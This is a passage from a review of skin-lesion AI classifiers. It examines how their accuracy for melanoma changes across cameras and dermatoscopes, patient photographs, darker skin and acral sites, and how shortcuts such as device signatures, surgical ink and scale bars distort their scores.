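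Averaging the scores from altered copies of one picture did not improve the main network's AUROC, but averaging the scores from several real photographs helped ADAE in Germany.

The network was also overconfident. After Young and colleagues calibrated it on their validation images, it should have been correct on 90.7% of the San Francisco referrals, but it was correct on only 77.2%. Calibration was better on test sets of only hand-picked, high-quality pictures. Picture quality may explain part of that difference, but the patients differed too.

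The network had been trained only on melanomas and nevi. When it misclassified actinic keratoses or seborrheic keratoses (a type of benign keratosis) as melanoma, its confidence was about as high as it was for real melanomas, so high confidence also did not show that a lesion was of a type the network had been trained on.

### ADAE with different phones and dermatoscopes

The German study of ADAE offers some counter-evidence. Heinlein and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the program's performance between camera setups (p = 0.068). The eight hospitals used four setups, each an iPhone attached to a HEINE dermatoscope. The test compared only three of them, because the fourth came from hospital 8, whose lesions the researchers had used to set the threshold.

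| Dermatoscope and phone | Hospitals | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEINE iC1, iPhone 7 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.903 | 90.9% | 65.3% |
| HEINE DELTAone, iPhone SE | 4 and 5 | 0.943 | 94.8% | 74.3% |
| HEINE Delta30, iPhone 7 | 6 and 7 | 0.912 | 92.5% | 67.2% |

A p-value of 0.068 means that if the setup made no difference, chance would still produce gaps at least this large in about 7% of such studies. Researchers usually call a result significant when that figure is below 5%. This result narrowly missed the cut-off, so it is weak evidence that the setups perform equally well.

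The test compares odds ratios. With the iC1, the odds that ADAE would flag a melanoma were about 19 times the odds that it would flag another lesion. The ratio was about 53 with the DELTAone and 25 with the Delta30. Differences that large would matter in a clinic, but the study was too small to show whether they are real.

A p-value below 0.05 would not have proved that cameras matter either, because each hospital used only one setup and differences between setups could come from the patients. Hospitals 6 and 7 had the same equipment, yet ADAE's AUROC was 0.890 at one and 0.934 at the other. That difference is slightly larger than the one between the best and worst setups.

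The dermatologists examined the lesions in person, without the phone, so their results give a rough check on whether some hospitals had harder lesions than others. Their performance hardly varied between the setups (p = 0.862), so there is no sign that one group of hospitals did. This makes a camera effect a little more plausible, but lesions can be harder for a program without being harder for a doctor.

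The comparison also covers only one maker of dermatoscopes and one maker of phones. ADAE combined six pictures of each lesion, which probably evened out some of the differences a single picture would have shown.

### Training on one device or on many

A network trained on pictures from many devices might be expected to cope better with a new one. Oloruntoba, Vestergaard and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Generalizability of Deep Learning Models*, found the opposite. They trained three networks of the same design to separate malignant from benign lesions:

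- The mixed-device network learned from the 25,331 training images of the 2019 ISIC contest.
- The small single-device network learned from 25,331 dermoscopic images supplied by MoleMap, a New Zealand company, all taken with the same camera system. The mix of diagnoses matched the contest images exactly.
- The large single-device network learned from 177,475 MoleMap images, which included clinical photographs.

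The networks were then tested on three outside collections. One, separate from AISC-2021, consisted of 569 images from Denmark that general practitioners had taken with an iPhone 6 and a handyscope, a dermatoscope that attaches to a phone. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

| Test images | Mixed-device network | Small single-device network | Large single-device network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | 0.950 | 0.877 | 0.960 |
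| Denmark, all 569 images | 0.759 | 0.831 | 0.861 |
| Queensland, 422 images | 0.850 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| ISIC 2020, 33,126 images | 0.763 | 0.815 | 0.828 |
| Denmark, good pictures | 0.794 | 0.864 | 0.886 |
| Denmark, fair pictures | 0.757 | 0.795 | 0.847 |
| Denmark, poor pictures | 0.591 | 0.735 | 0.742 |

On the Danish images, the mixed-device network's AUROC fell by 0.191, while the small single-device network's fell by 0.046. These falls exaggerate the difference between the networks, because the mixed-device network started from a higher score. That starting score may be too high, because Oloruntoba and colleagues describe the internal test as validation on the training images.

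Comparing the networks on the same outside images is fairer. The small single-device network's AUROC was 0.072 higher in Denmark and 0.052 higher on ISIC 2020. In Queensland it was only 0.014 higher, which was not statistically significant.

The Danish gap would be noticeable in practice. Dermatologists who assessed the cases remotely caught 82.9% of the malignant lesions. If both networks were set to catch the same share, the mixed-device network would raise about 219 false alarms among 411 benign lesions and the small single-device network about 143. The dermatologists raised about 85, although they also had patient details and several views of each lesion.

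Uniform pictures are only one possible reason for the single-device networks' advantage, because the two sources of training images also differ in their patients and labels. MoleMap's patients came from Australia and New Zealand, and dermatologists labelled nearly all of its images without a biopsy. Pathology confirmed many more of the diagnoses in the contest images.

MoleMap's labels may have helped its networks in Denmark, where 348 of the 569 diagnoses also rested on dermatologists' judgement. In Queensland, where pathology confirmed every diagnosis, the networks' advantage almost disappeared. But it returned on ISIC 2020, so labelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experiment compared only one mixed collection with one uniform collection, so it can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of other differences between the collections.

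The Danish result also applies more to skin cancer in general than to melanoma. Of the 158 lesions counted as malignant, only 20 were melanomas, while 80 were basal cell carcinomas and 50 were actinic keratoses or cancers confined to the outer layer of the skin.

The paper's text gives 5,995 malignant images for ISIC 2020, but its table lists 584 melanomas and no other cancers. The table is almost certainly right, because ADAE's training data, which combined the 2019 and 2020 contest images, contained 5,106 melanomas, 584 more than the 4,522 in the 2019 images alone.

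The mistake probably does not affect the AUROC figures. The mixed-device network's 95% confidence interval on ISIC 2020 is 0.743 to 0.783, about the width expected with 584 melanomas. With 5,995 malignant images, it would be less than half as wide.

In Denmark, all three networks and the dermatologists did better as picture quality improved. The general practitioners had received an hour's training with the equipment, but some of their pictures were off-centre, cut off part of the lesion or showed several lesions at once. Three assessors rated each picture as poor, fair or good. On poor pictures, the mixed-device network may have been no better than chance, as its confidence interval ran from 0.389 to 0.778. But the groups were small, and lesions that are hard to photograph may also be hard to diagnose.

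Bad pictures do not explain most of the mixed-device network's drop in AUROC. Even on good pictures, its AUROC was only 0.794, compared with 0.950 internally. The small single-device network scored 0.864 on good pictures, close to its internal AUROC of 0.877.

### Photographs taken by patients

Patients' own photographs are a harder test for classifiers, and studies of apps have often not used them. In the nine studies covered by *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a systematic review with a search up to April 2019, clinicians chose the lesions and took the pictures.

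In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2022) instead tested a network on 1,282 clinical photographs that people had posted in a melanoma forum on Reddit. The network, Model Dermatology, covers 184 skin disorders and is from the same line as the ModelDerm network in the MIDAS comparison. Its AUROC for malignancy was 0.800 on the Reddit photographs, compared with 0.969 on images from a South Korean hospital and 0.925 on images from Edinburgh.

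Poor picture quality seems to explain little of the fall in AUROC, although Han and colleagues blame it for the loss of performance. In their own data, the AUROC was only 0.810 even on the 787 pictures of adequate quality, and the 0.784 on the 495 inadequate ones was not significantly different. The reference standard may account for part of the fall, because five specialists voted on the Reddit diagnoses, while pathology confirmed the cancers in the hospital collections.

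Picture quality affected sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold much more than it affected the AUROC. At the more sensitive of the network's two thresholds, sensitivity fell from 74.1% on adequate pictures to 52.6% on inadequate ones, while specificity rose from 73.1% to 82.7%. Poor pictures seem to have lowered the scores of both malignant and benign lesions. Because the order of the scores changed little, the AUROC stayed about the same, but more cancers fell below the threshold. The 52.6% comes from only 38 suspected cancers, of which the network flagged 20.

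Poor pictures also made the network worse at naming the exact disorder. Its top-ranked diagnosis was correct for 43.2% of adequate pictures and 32.9% of inadequate ones. Six general physicians who assessed the same photographs showed no such decline. They were correct for 35.8% of the adequate pictures and 38.4% of the inadequate ones. The Danish dermatologists, however, did do worse with poorer pictures.

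## Do the classifiers do worse on darker skin?

Some classifiers do much worse on ordinary photographs of dark skin. Nobody knows yet whether dermoscopic classifiers miss more melanomas in people with brown or black skin, because researchers have tested them on very few melanomas from these patients. Skin colour is only one possible cause of the losses in accuracy measured so far.

### How many public images show dark skin

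*Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 freely available collections containing 106,950 images. Only 2,236 of the images (2.1%) were labelled with a Fitzpatrick skin type. Another 200 came from a collection that described its patients' skin types only as a group. Of these 2,436 images, ten showed type V skin and one type VI.

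Some unlabelled images may also show dark skin, but the origins of the collections suggest that few do. Of the 14 collections that stated a country, 11 came entirely from Europe, North America or Oceania, and none came from Africa. Two of the other three, from South Korea and Brazil, consist of ordinary photographs. The third, the test set of the 2019 ISIC contest, is dermoscopic and includes images from clinics in Turkey and Argentina.

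Newer counts show little improvement in labelling. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, a 2024 review, found 54 public collections, in which skin type was generally missing. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, from March 2026, counted 35 collections, three of which had skin-tone labels. The ISIC Archive still has no systematic skin-tone labels. Without labels, developers can't check whether a classifier does worse on dark skin, even if their test images include it.

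*A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* adds dermoscopic images and clinical photographs with the patients' skin types, so researchers can now test classifiers on a Latin American population. The dataset can't replace images of African or South Asian patients.

Studies in clinics also include few patients with dark skin. In the German study of ADAE, 6 of the 1,716 patients had type V or VI skin. In MIDAS, the American collection, 16.8% of patients had types III to VI, a range that includes many people usually considered white.

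### Measuring skin tone from a picture

Doctors usually assign a Fitzpatrick type by asking about sunburn or looking at the patient. Researchers who have only a picture can instead calculate the individual typology angle (ITA), which describes the colour of the skin itself:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

Here L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b is the balance between blue and yellow, with higher values for yellower skin. By the usual convention, skin with an angle above 55° is very light, 41° to 55° light, 28° to 41° intermediate, 10° to 28° tan, −30° to 10° brown, and below −30° dark. Skin with an L of 65 and a b of 15 has an angle of 45°, so it counts as light.

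The angle is reliable when a calibrated instrument measures a patch of bare skin, but in a dermoscopic image the lesion may fill most of the frame. If half the measured pixels belong to a mole with a lightness of 35, the average lightness in the example falls from 65 to 50. The angle then drops to 0°, which classes a light-skinned patient as brown.

Researchers can exclude the lesion, but vignetting is strongest at the edge of the picture, where the remaining skin is. Lighting and exposure also affect the angle. If a slightly dark exposure lowers the lightness from 65 to 57, the angle falls to 25° and the same skin moves from light to tan. White balance also shifts the angle by changing the b value. In HAM10000, the angle partly reflects the colour corrections that Tschandl and colleagues made by hand.

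An ITA calculated from an ordinary dermoscopic image is therefore a rough estimate, and its errors can be mistaken for an effect of skin tone on accuracy. If a clinic's pictures are too dark, its patients may appear darker-skinned and the classifier may also be less accurate.

### The gap in ordinary photographs

The clearest evidence of a gap comes from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection of clinical photographs. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues designed it to compare light and dark skin while keeping the diagnoses as similar as possible (*Disparities in Dermatology AI*, 2021).

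The researchers searched Stanford's records from 2010 to 2020 for Black patients with a biopsied lesion. For each lesion, they looked for one with the same microscopic diagnosis in a patient with type I or II skin. The matched patient had to be the same sex and within ten years in age. The two diagnoses also had to fall within the same three-year period, because phone cameras had improved over the decade. If there was no match, they used a lesion with a similar diagnosis, such as another type of non-melanoma skin cancer.

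The first version contained 440 photographs, typically taken with a clinic smartphone from about 15 centimetres away. Of these, 208 showed light skin (types I and II), including 49 cancers, and 207 showed dark skin (types V and VI), including 48 cancers. Dermatologists' ratings of photo quality did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Daneshjou and colleagues tested versions of ModelDerm and DeepDerm, which were also in the MIDAS comparison, along with a network they had trained on HAM10000. The table gives the AUROC for separating malignant from benign lesions. "Common diseases" leaves out diagnoses with an incidence below 1 in 10,000.

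| Network | Its own earlier test | Types I–II | Types V–VI | Types I–II, common diseases | Types V–VI, common diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

All three networks had a lower AUROC on dark skin than on light skin, but the drop from their own tests to DDI's photographs of light skin was larger. DeepDerm's AUROC, for example, fell by 0.27 between its own test and DDI's light-skinned patients, and by another 0.11 between light and dark skin. DDI contains only lesions that a doctor chose to biopsy, which makes the benign ones harder to recognise on any skin. The HAM10000 network was also trained without any ordinary photographs.

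The difference between light and dark skin is uncertain for each network on its own. Based on a rough reading of the published confidence intervals, only the HAM10000 network's difference would be statistically significant.

The gap in sensitivity was larger. ModelDerm flagged 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, while DeepDerm flagged 69% and 23%. Both differences were statistically significant. The HAM10000 network flagged only about 4% of all the cancers, so its threshold was useless for these photographs.

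DeepDerm's sensitivity is lower on dark skin partly because it flags fewer lesions there, both benign and malignant. Daneshjou and colleagues did not report its specificity, but they reported its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged lesions that are malignant. Based on these figures, DeepDerm flagged about 135 of the 208 lesions on light skin and about 60 of the 207 on dark skin. On light skin, it flagged 69% of the malignant lesions but also nearly two-thirds of the benign ones, so its sensitivity there overstates how well it distinguished between them.

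DeepDerm's AUROC on dark skin was 0.50, so it was no better at finding cancers than picking lesions at random. A lower threshold for dark skin would have caught more cancers, but only because it would have flagged more lesions.

When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diseases, the AUROC gap disappeared for ModelDerm but not for the other two networks. DeepDerm still flagged 71% of the common cancers on light skin and 31% on dark skin. Rare diagnoses therefore explain only part of the loss. None of these figures is for melanoma alone.

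### Other evidence for a gap

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, combined six studies that reported results by skin type. The pooled AUROC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI.

The meta-analysis covered dermoscopic, clinical and smartphone images, and its AUROC also varied by setting, from 0.90 in specialist clinics to 0.81 with smartphones. If people with darker skin appeared more often in the smartphone studies, the setting may explain some of the difference between skin types.

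*Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a narrative review, reports that a skin image search app was right 17% of the time on type VI skin, compared with 69.9% on lighter skin. The comparison isn't fair, because the 69.9% came from the app's training results. The test also covered conditions such as dermatitis and fungal infections, which have little bearing on melanoma.

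The other is a test of ChatGPT-4o, a general chatbot rather than a dedicated skin-lesion classifier. It recognised 100% of the melanomas on skin types I and II, 29% on types III and IV, and 43% on types V and VI. The widths of the confidence intervals are consistent with groups of only 5, 7 and 7 melanomas. With so few melanomas, two or three different answers would have changed the results substantially.

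### ADAE and the trouble with small groups

In dermoscopic data from Germany, by contrast, Heinlein and colleagues found that ADAE's AUROC was lowest for the fairest skin and rose with each darker type up to type IV. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Skin type | Lesions | Melanomas flagged | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
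| I | 149 | 71 of 77 | 84% to 96% | 59.7% | 0.865 |
| II | 797 | 358 of 390 | 89% to 94% | 67.3% | 0.912 |
| III | 531 | 149 of 160 | 88% to 96% | 71.2% | 0.938 |
| IV | 39 | 9 of 9 | 70% to 100% | 56.7% | 0.985 |
| V and VI | 5 | 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% | 25% | – |

The lower AUROC for type I skin is fairly credible, because Marchetti and colleagues also found that ADAE did worse on type I skin in New York. Melanomas on very fair skin may have less pigment, and ADAE did badly on the few lesions without pigment. Age may also explain part of the difference, since ADAE was less accurate for older patients.

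The AUROC of 0.985 for type IV is much less certain because it depends on only nine melanomas. If a tenth had scored below every benign lesion, the AUROC would have been 0.89. Specificity was also lower for type IV than for types I to III, as ADAE raised false alarms for 13 of the 30 benign lesions. The nine melanomas scored higher than almost all of those 13, so a higher threshold would have removed many of the false alarms in this group, but no one could have known that in advance.

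There is almost no data to analyse for skin types V and VI. Heinlein and colleagues left them out of their test for differences between skin types, so its finding of no significant association (p = 0.587) applies only to types I to IV.

Even 20 melanomas would not settle the question. Suppose a classifier flags 18 of 20 melanomas on dark skin, a sensitivity of 90%. A common way to calculate the 95% confidence interval is the Wilson formula, also used for the table above:

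(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity (0.9), n is the number of melanomas (20) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the classifier could miss as few as 3 melanomas in every 100 or as many as 30. If it had flagged 180 of 200 melanomas, the sensitivity would still be 90%, but the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%.

Comparing two groups takes even more cases. A study would need about 200 melanomas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% on light skin to 80% on dark skin. The seven German test hospitals contributed one melanoma on type V or VI skin in roughly two years. A study with enough cases would have to recruit in countries where many more patients have dark skin, or combine cases from many places.

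ModelDerm, which reads clinical photographs, is further evidence that classifiers do not always do worse on darker skin. Chiou and colleagues found that its accuracy on MIDAS was 78% for skin types III to VI and 59% for types I and II. The F1 scores were close, at 0.57 and 0.53, so much of the difference in accuracy reflects how many lesions in each group were malignant. Chiou and colleagues suggest that ModelDerm's largely South Korean training images helped it on darker skin. That explanation fits its results on common diseases in DDI, where its AUROC was about the same for light and dark skin.

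### Is unfamiliar disease the bigger problem?

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, a September 2026 preprint, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues argue that unfamiliar diseases cause more of the loss in accuracy than skin tone does. They compared four networks. The "cancer baseline" was trained on HAM10000 and the 2019 ISIC contest images, DermLIP and MONET on a wide range of skin pictures with accompanying text, and DINOv3 on general images.

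The researchers froze the networks, so that further training could not change their filters, and removed any final layer that gave a diagnosis. The remaining layers converted each picture into a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers, called features. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the features of 70% of the patients in a collection and tested it on the other 30%. This shows how easily a simple model can separate the diagnoses using the features the network has already learned to extract.

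The researchers measured the effect of skin tone on a larger version of DDI, with 656 photographs. They compared the model's balanced accuracy in telling benign from malignant lesions across three groups of skin types: I and II, III and IV, and V and VI. They measured the effect of unfamiliar disease on SCIN, an American collection made up mostly of inflammation, infections and other conditions that aren't growths. For SCIN, the model had to choose among seven broad categories.

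| Measure | Cancer baseline | DermLIP | MONET | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on familiar cancer images | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy on SCIN | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Gap between best and worst skin-tone group in DDI | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 95% interval for that gap | 0.03–0.28 | 0.03–0.26 | 0.02–0.20 | 0.05–0.31 |

The skin-tone gap had no consistent direction. The cancer baseline did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

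These results neither establish a skin-tone gap nor rule one out. Each group had only 55 to 77 test photographs, and subtracting the worst score from the best gives a positive number even when the scores differ only by chance. If each group had 65 photographs, a quarter of them malignant, and the model was right 60% of the time in every group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.12, close to what Kunwor and colleagues found. But the upper ends of their intervals range from 0.20 to 0.31, and gaps that large would be serious in a clinic. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the study was too small for strong claims about direction.

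The drop from 0.62 to 0.21 is also hard to compare with the skin-tone gap. The familiar cancer images had eight possible diagnoses, SCIN had seven categories and DDI had two. Random guessing would score about 0.13, 0.14 and 0.50 respectively, so a loss of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing in each.

The type of picture changed along with the disease. The cancer baseline was trained on dermoscopic images, while SCIN and DDI contain clinical photographs. DINOv3 did better than the cancer baseline on SCIN despite having no dermatology-specific training, perhaps because its training images were more like ordinary photographs. Kunwor and colleagues also checked, without fitting any model, whether pictures of the same kind of condition had similar features. The cancer baseline grouped the SCIN conditions barely better than chance, but this check does not separate the effect of the disease from that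 of the type of picture either.

The 0.62 may be too high because copies of the same picture may have ended up in both the training and test sets. Kunwor and colleagues pooled HAM10000 with the 2019 contest images, which already included HAM10000.

Finally, the study and the original DDI test measured different things. Daneshjou and colleagues tested finished classifiers as they were, while Kunwor and colleagues fitted their model to some of the DDI photographs, including some of dark skin, before testing it on the rest. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), the final DDI paper, found that further training on DDI closed the gap between light and dark skin. A small gap after such training therefore does not rule out a large one in a classifier that has never learned from dark skin.

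The preprint's main finding is of limited use for melanoma screening, because a classifier that cannot distinguish eczema from ringworm may still separate melanomas from moles. It matters more for a general skin app, whose users may photograph any rash.

### What skin colour itself could change

Brown lesions stand out less on darker skin, and redness is harder to see. A network that learned to recognise melanoma partly from those contrasts may give the same kind of lesion a lower score on darker skin. DeepDerm's results fit this explanation, because it flagged less than half as many lesions on dark skin as on light skin, although the diagnoses were nearly the same.

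But classifiers may do worse on any skin colour that was rare in their training images, whether dark or light. Wen and colleagues cite a classifier trained mainly on East Asian skin that did worse on lesions of white patients in the United States. The success of further training on DDI also suggests that dark skin is not inherently too difficult for these networks.

The effect might be smaller in dermoscopic images. The lesion takes up more of the picture, so the surrounding skin has less influence, and the dermatoscope provides its own light. No study described here has tested this by comparing matched melanomas on light and dark skin through a dermatoscope.

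### Acral melanoma

A classifier that worked equally well on every skin colour could still do worse for people with dark skin, because their melanomas tend to occur in different places. Acral melanoma, which affects the palms, soles or nail units, makes up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin, mainly because they are much less likely to get the types that sunlight helps cause.

Palms and soles have a pattern of ridges and furrows that skin elsewhere lacks. In a harmless mole there, the pigment usually follows the furrows, while in an early melanoma it tends to follow the ridges. A network trained on few such lesions may not learn the difference and may treat the harmless stripes as a sign of melanoma. Palms and soles also have less pigment than other skin, even in people with very dark skin, so errors on these lesions may have little to do with skin colour.

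In the German study, ADAE's balanced accuracy on palms and soles was 0.649, compared with 0.798 for the dermatologists. Its losses there were mostly false alarms:

| Palms and soles | ADAE | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Other lesions cleared | 7 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Balanced accuracy (95% interval) | 0.649 (0.508–0.774) | 0.798 (0.642–0.944) |

ADAE cleared 39% of the non-melanoma lesions on palms and soles, compared with 67% across the whole study. The 95% interval for the 39% runs from about 20% to 61%, so the extra false alarms are probably not due to chance alone. Its sensitivity on palms and soles was 91%, but the interval of 62% to 98% is too wide to tell whether it misses more melanomas there than elsewhere.

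Heinlein and colleagues also reported results for acral lentiginous melanoma, the main microscopic type found on palms and soles. ADAE flagged 17 of 19 cases (89%, interval 69% to 97%) and the dermatologists recognised 16. At least eight of these melanomas were not recorded as on a palm or sole, probably because the study counted lesions labelled "foot" as leg lesions and those labelled "hand" as arm lesions.

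These figures are mildly reassuring about missed melanomas, but nearly all the patients had light skin and the study excluded lesions under the nails. It therefore provides no evidence about nail melanoma and very little about acral melanoma in people with dark skin.

DERM excludes lesions on the palms, soles and nails. This prevents false reassurance from the software, but melanomas in people with dark skin are more likely to be at these sites, so the software will assess a smaller share of them. If a larger share of patients with dark skin are sent to a human assessor, they will benefit less from any time the software saves. DERM's published accuracy would not reveal this, because it covers only eligible lesions.

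### Who is referred, and who labels the picture

Clinics also differ in which patients they see and which lesions they biopsy. If doctors are slower to suspect skin cancer on dark skin, the cancers that reach a study may be larger and easier to recognise. If they biopsy only the strangest-looking moles, the benign lesions in the study will be harder to distinguish from cancer. The first effect would raise measured accuracy on dark skin and the second would lower it, so either could produce a difference in accuracy between skin types.

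DDI's matching removes only some of this difference. It paired lesions by diagnosis, or by a related diagnosis when necessary, but not by size or stage. Doctors' reasons for taking a biopsy could also have differed within a pair.

Labelling is another possible source of error. Dermatologists label many training images by eye, and those tested in the final DDI paper also did worse on dark skin, so a network may learn some mistakes from its labels. If a test uses visual diagnoses as the reference standard, the same kind of mistake could make a wrong answer count as correct.

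This second problem doesn't affect DDI, because pathology confirmed every diagnosis in it. Wrong training labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap either. Pathology had confirmed every cancer in HAM10000, yet the network trained on it had the largest difference in AUROC between light and dark skin.

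## Why do the classifiers fail on unfamiliar images?

A classifier can lose accuracy because the new images look different from its training images, the diagnoses occur in different proportions, or the same appearance no longer indicates the same diagnosis. Some networks also rely on features unrelated to disease, such as ink or a scale bar, so adding or removing these features can change the result for the same lesion.

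### Three ways the data can change

Let x be an image and y the lesion's diagnosis. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of image and diagnosis at a clinic. There are two ways to split it into factors:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Here P(y) is how often each diagnosis occurs, and P(x | y) describes what lesions with that diagnosis look like. P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each diagnosis given the image. A classifier's scores estimate P(y | x) for the clinics that supplied its training images.

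When the frequency of diagnoses changes, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. For example, a classifier might move from a cancer clinic where 10% of lesions are melanomas to a general practice where 1% are. In the invented table of 100 lesions, a score of 0.40 was 2.25 times as common among melanomas as among benign lesions, so by Bayes' rule that score multiplies the odds of melanoma by 2.25. A lesion with that score then has a 20% probability of being melanoma at the cancer clinic and 2% at the general practice. The classifier's calibration therefore gets worse, but its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same.

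A change in the images alters their distribution, P(x), but not the probability of each diagnosis for a given image, P(y | x). Suppose staff at a new clinic hold the camera further away, so that lesions look smaller in the frame. The network has had little training on such pictures and may estimate the diagnosis poorly, which can lower sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. Smartphone photographs vary in distance, lighting, resolution, background and hardware, according to *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a paper from October 2026.

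The same appearance can also come to indicate a different diagnosis, so that P(y | x) changes for a reason other than how common each diagnosis is. For example, the pathologists who re-read old specimens at Massachusetts General Hospital changed many diagnoses from nevus to melanoma. A network trained on the old labels would have learned to classify as benign some lesions that today's pathologists call cancer. This kind of change can worsen every measure of performance, including AUROC, and even a perfect estimate of the old P(y | x) would now be wrong.

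### How a network learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training images without being a sign of disease. It starts with a signature, a trace in the image of where it came from. HAM10000 has several, because its oldest images are scanned film slides, the Queensland ones come from dermatoscopes used with gel or alcohol, and many of the Vienna ones come from MoleMax HD, a mole-monitoring system. *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* describes similar differences in resolution and preparation across the 2019 contest's training images. Networks can pick up such traces easily. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) cite research in which networks easily distinguished camera models.

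A source's signature helps a classifier predict the diagnosis when the case mix differs between sources. Doctors in Vienna use MoleMax to monitor the moles of high-risk patients. Tschandl and colleagues included 3,954 MoleMax images in HAM10000, of which 3,720 show nevi and only 24 show melanomas. MoleMax supplied 55% of the nevi in the collection but 2% of the melanomas.

Training then strengthens the network's reliance on the signature, because using it reduces errors. Suppose an image carries the MoleMax signature, but the lesion's appearance makes melanoma 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1. The signature is about 26 times as common among the nevi as among the melanomas. If the network combines the two clues as though they were independent, the odds fall to about 0.16 to 1, a probability of 13%. Showing the network every diagnosis equally often would not prevent this, because 55% of the nevus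 images and 2% of the melanoma images would still come from MoleMax.

In Vienna's monitoring programme, the lower score would usually be right. But if another clinic used MoleMax to photograph every suspicious lesion, the signature would not help predict the diagnosis, and the network would score that clinic's melanomas too low.

Some clues outside the lesion are relevant to diagnosis. Combalia and colleagues suggest that a network may be able to estimate a patient's age, which affects melanoma risk, from sun damage in the surrounding skin. In HAM10000, though, severe sun damage is also characteristic of images from the Queensland practice, so the same feature can indicate both a patient's risk and where the image was taken.

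### The MoleMax result in the 2019 contest

The contest results by source suggest that the algorithms used this shortcut. The 25 best algorithms correctly labelled 99% of the MoleMax nevi but none of the MoleMax melanomas. The table compares the results by source with the make-up of HAM10000, which was part of the training set.

| Source of the images | Melanomas in HAM10000 | Test nevi labelled correctly | Test melanomas labelled correctly |
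|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, MoleMax | 24 of 3,954 (0.6%) | 99% | 0% |
| Vienna, other digital images | 680 of 3,363 (20%) | 88% | 71% |
| Vienna, scanned slides | 67 of 439 (15%) | 90% | 100% |
| Queensland | 342 of 2,259 (15%) | 73% | 68% |
| Barcelona | – | 74% | 70% |
| "External" | – | 92% | 75% |

The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks because the test set probably included very few MoleMax melanomas. The article's main text doesn't give the number, but all 25 algorithms labelled every one of them a nevus, which would be unlikely with a large and varied group. If the test images had the same mix as HAM10000, 500 MoleMax images would include about three melanomas. The 100% for scanned slides may come from an equally small group.

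The melanomas themselves may have been harder to classify, because those found during regular monitoring tend to be early ones, which can look much like nevi. Combalia and colleagues attribute the result to the different proportions of melanomas and nevi in each source. The 99% for nevi doesn't show which explanation is right, because the Vienna doctors also monitored some randomly chosen, inconspicuous nevi, which are easy to classify.

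HAM10000 includes pairs of pictures that show the same melanoma through two dermoscopic systems, which would allow a better test. If a network that had not been trained on those lesions gave the MoleMax pictures lower scores than their counterparts, the signature would be the likely cause.

The "external" images probably come from the clinics that supplied no training data. If so, the algorithms did better on images from those clinics than on images from Barcelona, so an unfamiliar source does not always reduce accuracy.

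### Ink, scale bars and coloured patches

The clearest evidence for shortcuts comes from experiments that alter the image but not the lesion. Doctors often draw on the skin with violet ink to mark a lesion for surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network on photographs of 130 lesions taken before and after such ink was added, and on copies of the marked photographs cropped to remove the ink. The network was approved for medical use in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

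In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) did the same with scale bars, the small rulers that some dermatoscopes add to a picture. They digitally placed bars from six manufacturers on pictures of 130 lesions and tested Moleanalyzer pro. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Pictures | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Nevi wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
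|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |
| No scale bar | 20 | 13 | 0.953 |
| The four bars that lowered specificity | 20 to 22 | 60 to 107 | 0.520 and 0.848 for the two bars with a significant fall |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. AUROC fell by much less than specificity, so the ink must have raised the scores of both nevi and melanomas, pushing many nevi over the threshold. Cropping out the ink left fewer false alarms than the pictures without ink had produced. The tighter framing may also have helped by removing surrounding skin.

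The scale bars had a more varied effect. Two of the six did not significantly change specificity. With the worst one, the network flagged all 107 nevi but still missed at least one melanoma. Its ranking of the lesions may have been no better than chance.

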